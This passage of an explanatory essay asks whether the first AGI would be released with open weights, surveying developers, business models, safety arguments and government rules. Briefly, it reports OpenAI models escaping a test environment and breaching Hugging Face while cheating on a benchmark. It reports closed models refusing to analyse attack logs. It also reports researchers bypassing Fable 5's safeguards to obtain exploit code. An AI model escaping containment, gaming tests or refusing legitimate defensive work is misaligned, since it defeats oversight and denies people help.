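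Mistral opened a paid preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 October (Stanciuc, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, 2026). It released them on 29 October, after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). The extra training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%. Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding.

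Mistral is still some way from the lead. In a blind comparison that Mistral itself published, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's answers on 78% of coding prompts. Lambert put the October preview at 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 55 later that month. Mistral is therefore very unlikely to build the first AGI, though it would probably release the weights if it did.

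### Four Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, made the best-known Chinese argument for openness in a July 2024 interview with the business outlet 36Kr. He said that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage, and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. In his view, the lasting advantage is the know-how a team builds through its work. He argued that a team loses little by publishing, and that the respect it earns helps attract talented people. He said DeepSeek would not become closed-source because it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first. He also described AGI as the company's aim.

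Together, these statements come close to promising an open AGI. But Liang was speaking for a small challenger funded by his own hedge fund, six months before R1 made it famous. His argument about know-how also weakens as models improve, because a rival that downloaded an AGI would gain some of the know-how he expected to keep.

Moonshot kept its early Kimi models closed and began releasing the weights of its flagship models with Kimi K2 in July 2025, half a year after R1. Justin Wong, an engineer there, wrote in a blog post that month that a closed K2 would have attracted far less attention, and that outside programmers had quickly begun to improve the software around it. He also thought that a developer that releases its weights can't hide a mediocre model behind a polished product. The first two reasons matter most to a company that few people have heard of. The third would also apply to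 an AGI, although its developer could prove the model's quality in other ways.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3, its best model, in August 2026. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, its founder, the computer scientist Jie Tang, warned that open releases had led some people to believe China had overtaken the United States, when the gap might be widening. Z.ai had sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange two days earlier, so it would now have to satisfy outside investors if it gave away an AGI.

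Alibaba has reversed itself on opening its flagship models. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence and said that Alibaba's Qwen models would take an open route and become the Android of the AI era. In August 2026 the company published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but on 16 November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, with closed weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model Alibaba had ever opened, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum (PyTorchKR, 2026, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*), so its release was the exception, although Stan contrasts the closed launch with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba has promised to open only the smaller Qwen4 models.

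Neither account gives Alibaba's reason, but the model's design suggests one. Qwen3.8-Max used a larger version of an earlier Alibaba architecture, whereas Alibaba's engineers redesigned three main parts of the network for Qwen4-Max. On the company's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Publishing the weights would show competitors the new design and let other hosts offer the same savings.

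Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max even though it was not the world's best model. According to PyTorchKR's count, it came first on four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba reported. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.6 and Kimi K3.1, whose weights anyone could already download, scored 67.2.

### Whether Beijing could stop a release

The Chinese government could very probably stop a Chinese company from releasing a model's weights, provided it acted before they were online. China's export-control law covers technology as well as goods, and in 2020 the government began requiring export licences for several AI techniques, including the kind of recommendation system TikTok uses. Uploading weights to Hugging Face, an American site, makes them available abroad, so officials could plausibly call it an export. They could also pressure the company informally, since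 its founders and staff live in China.

So far Beijing has encouraged open release. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for support for open-source communities. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad and make foreign developers less dependent on American suppliers. An AGI would strain that policy, because open release would let every rival state download the most valuable technology in the country. The government might accept that in exchange for a Chinese standard used worldwide. But the final decision may not belong to a Chinese founder, so statements like Liang's in 2024 are evidence only of what the founder wants.

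### Do developers close their models as they near the lead?

This record could mean that developers open their models while they are behind and close them as they approach the lead. Mozilla's ranking for 1 September 2026 fits that pattern, with four closed models at the top and four open ones next. But some companies may lead partly because they are closed, since selling access brings in money for chips. Companies that changed their policy are better evidence than a single ranking, which can't separate cause from effect.

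Several leading developers have withheld the weights of their most competitive models and released weights when they were behind. OpenAI released GPT-2 but withheld GPT-3, which was well ahead of any other model. Mistral withheld its flagship when that model ranked just behind GPT-4, and it now releases models that trail the leaders by a wide margin. Moonshot began releasing the weights of its flagships after DeepSeek had overtaken it in public attention. Meta sells access to its strongest model and releases the weights of a weaker one.

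Being behind is not enough to make a developer open its best model. Google kept Gemini closed while it was trying to catch up with GPT-4, xAI has withheld the weights of each new Grok since 2024 without holding a lasting lead, and Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max while an open competitor was beating it on important tests.

Other developers have published models that were close to the lead. DeepSeek released R1 when it was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. More recently, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as promised, when the model was close behind the best closed one. Google went further in 2018 when it published BERT, a language model that had just set records on eleven standard tests, so a leader has released the best model in its field at least once.

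Google had no business selling access to language models when it released BERT in 2018, and BERT was worth more to it inside its own search engine. How a company makes money seems to explain these cases better than its rank does. Axios similarly wrote of the July 2026 letter that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI sell access to their best models and withhold the weights whether they are ahead or behind. Mistral sells customers control over the model, so it has to give them the weights. Alibaba can attract cloud customers with small open models and charge for the large one.

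Moonshot fits this explanation least well, because it also sells access to its models but still released the weights of its best one. That release is the strongest recent evidence that a developer near the frontier might release an AGI with open weights. But since OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, no developer in the table appears to have released the weights of a model that beat every closed one.

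## Safety objections, government rules and public opinion

A developer with good business reasons to publish an AGI's weights might still decide that release was too dangerous, or a government might forbid it. Critics of open release worry most that nobody can undo it. If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can withdraw it, add a filter or cut off a user. Once the weights are public, the developer has no such control over copies held by other people. Those people can remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot see what they use the model for.

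Safety researchers have long expected these problems to grow as models improve. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) accepted that openness had brought large benefits but concluded that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who now works on AI safety, addressed AGI in a July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He supports open release while its benefits exceed its risks, but he thinks the public should decide democratically whether to release an AGI, because a chief executive making that decision would be risking other people's lives.

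### Anthropic's request for testing

In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, which it could do without publishing the model. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models wouldn't help prevent such attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

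Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He added that the tests would work only if they were global, so China would have to agree to them.

Such a test could prevent the release of an open AGI without a ban. Testers could assess a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, but they would have to assume that some users of an open one would remove its safeguards. The same AGI might therefore pass only if its weights were kept closed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found Amodei's statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so the statement's praise for harmless ones may soon apply to few leading models.

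David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, conceded that a ban on open-weight models would shield American labs from competition but denied that this was his aim. Many of his opponents also have money at stake, so examining motives does little to settle the dispute.

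### The case for open platforms

Yann LeCun has made the best-known principled argument for openness. In interviews in 2023 and 2024, he predicted that AI assistants would supply most of what people read and learn. He argued that a few companies should not control all of these assistants, for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. He also expected well-meaning people to outmatch criminals because they would have more and better AI. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* and opposed any regulatory barrier to open-source AI. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told a congressional committee that year that open models let outsiders check how AI systems work and hold their makers to account.

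Both firms were among the 25 original signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Mozilla and Nvidia also signed. The letter appeared a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which had led officials in Washington to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI, as Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Google and OpenAI soon signed too. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, but Anthropic was not among them.

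The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They also argue that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Amodei replied that open weights might just as easily help attackers more than defenders, and that testing should settle the question.

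The best evidence for the signatories' view comes from Hugging Face itself. In July 2026, closed OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reported that commercial closed models refused, on security grounds, to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face's staff used open models on their own machines. This is a good reason to have strong open models that no supplier can withhold. It is a weaker reason to publish the strongest model in existence, because Hugging Face managed with open models that trailed the best closed ones.

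The letter doesn't mention AGI. Its signatories advise organisations to save frontier models for the hardest problems and to use cheaper, specialised models for everything else. A company could follow that advice even if the only AGI were closed.

Another argument for openness is that companies may fail to keep their weights secret. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that most technology companies were far from able to stop China from stealing their weights, so closing models would mainly deprive start-ups and universities of access. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg's answer to theft was to give the technology away. But a thief would probably keep stolen weights private, while publishing them would also make them available to everyone who could not have stolen them.

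### Where attack is cheaper than defence

Zuckerberg argues that distributing superintelligence would help balance power. In Meta's August 2026 letter, he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He expects wide access to improve security against hacking too, because people would use their AI to find and repair weaknesses. The police, the army and other defenders also have more computing power than criminals, so they could get more intelligence out of the same weights.

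The courtroom example suits his argument because a judge hears both lawyers before deciding. Hacking partly fits the argument. A defender with more computers can find a flaw first, and one repair can protect every user of a program. But hospitals and factories may take months to install the repair, and an intruder needs only one that hasn't installed it. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told TIME that such attacks are a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and little money.

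Miotti's version of the objection is that attackers have to succeed only once. If defenders stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. People can tolerate those odds for most hacking, but not for engineered pandemics.

More computing power also helps less against a pandemic. An AGI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. An unchecked outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about a million-fold (2^20) in 100 days. Amodei fears that capable models could soon help people turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The balance Zuckerberg describes requires defenders to protect people with AI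 about as fast as attackers can harm them with it, which is probably not possible in biology.

He answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants governments to control dangerous materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. If harmful cases began to appear, he would change strategy. The first two steps make sense whether AGI is open or closed, but a change of strategy would come too late for weights that were already public.

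### A lead of six months

Alexander is more relaxed, though he doubts that open weights can last. He argues that a lead of about six months for closed models limits the danger of an AI takeover. If closed developers learned to control their models but open ones remained dangerous, the developers would have half a year to warn people and prepare, and their stronger models could help with defence afterwards.

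Alexander expects small terrorist disasters to come before large ones. The median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorism incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero, and AI should make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Governments would panic after the first few deaths and ban open weights. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attacks between those two stages.

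This reasoning applies to an open AGI that follows a closed one. It fails if the first AGI is open, because nobody will have had six months with anything comparable. A ban after the first attack would apply only to later models, and copies of the AGI that helped the attacker would still be on thousands of computers.

Opposition to open weights is weaker than supporters of open weights sometimes suppose. Alexander writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, and he knows of none that campaigns mainly for a ban. A few have proposed policies that would end open-weights releases, but they regard this as an unfortunate side effect. He is neutral himself, partly because he thinks safety advocates would lose and use up goodwill they need elsewhere.

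### Making a release safer

A developer can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so removing the material eliminated about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the improvement evidently came from skills that Moonshot wanted to keep, such as general programming and reasoning.

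Filtering may work better in biology, where an attacker needs more specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats before training small language models. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge for far longer than models with conventional safeguards did, and their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

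That exception matters a great deal for an AGI, because a system that can do nearly all intellectual work can learn from a textbook a user gives it. If a developer made it unable to learn biology, it would arguably no longer be an AGI. Amodei mentions promising research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, and says that tests should establish how far such methods reduce the risk. For now, filtering is a stronger argument for publishing models somewhat below AGI than for publishing an AGI.

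### American policy since 2024

US officials have considered restricting open weights several times but have so far declined to do so. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. An export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain closed models but exempted published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release them.

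Kimi K3 reopened the argument in July 2026, and officials considered procurement limits and security warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use the laboratories' technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In September Mozilla's technology chief wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. In November officials were discussing a milder measure, requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, found no sign yet of a formal rule.

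The government has also left open models out of its safety reviews. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before wider release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework officials showed companies at a meeting in August applies only to closed models and states that it does not restrict open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials said at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open weights.

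The reviews cover closed models but omit open-weight ones, which is odd from a safety point of view because developers can withdraw only the closed models after release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including both. A Just Security article, however, warns that shutting down American open-weight work would push the world towards Chinese models without slowing China.

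### The order against Fable 5

Ten days after signing an order that relied on voluntary cooperation, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. On 12 June it received a directive to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

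The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code exploiting one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

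None of this could have happened with open weights, because three days after a release people all over the world would have had copies, and neither the government nor the developer could have switched them off or added the filter. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that is kept in one place. A government that knows this has to decide before the developer uploads the weights. If officials were willing to pull a closed model over a fairly minor bypass, they would probably scrutinize an American company about to publish an AGI very closely.

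### Could any rule in force block the weights?

In the United States, no federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model. Executive Order 14409 doesn't authorise a licensing system either, but its disclaimer to that effect covers only one section of the order and doesn't limit the Commerce Department's export powers. The department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the clearest fit for these powers because they are the technology itself. It is more doubtful that the powers cover access to a model through a website.

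So the department could probably block the release of an American AGI's weights if it acted in time, but the company would have arguments against the order in court. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export rules exempt widely disseminated software, an exemption that reflects the constitutional protection of free speech. The exemption would very likely apply once the weights had spread, and an order would be pointless by then anyway. Whether it applies before publication is unsettled. American officials have no comparable power over a Chinese developer's upload, though they could restrict what Americans do with the file.

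California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not let the state block a release. A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The European Union has a more explicit power. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and an AGI would almost certainly exceed that. Developers of open models are excused from some paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk, in which case they must also assess and reduce the dangers. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine one that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever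 is higher. This could keep an AGI off the European market, but a developer could still publish it elsewhere under a licence that excluded Europeans, and the file would reach Europe within hours.

### What the public wants

Polls suggest that Americans would support government intervention, although few of the questions are about weights. In late June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked American voters to choose between two approaches to AI. The country could take a careful, controlled approach that prevented the release of tools terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against it, or move as fast as possible to be the first with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose the careful approach.

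That wording favours the cautious side a good deal. It mentions terrorists in one option and gives the other no benefit except winning a race, so voters who dislike racing and voters who fear open weights choose the same answer. Gallup used more neutral terms when it surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. It found 80% in favour of keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. But data security is popular in its own right, and a person could want such rules and still want to download models.

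The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. People who oppose building such a system presumably oppose publishing its weights too. But a majority would probably also oppose a handful of companies being the only owners of AGI.
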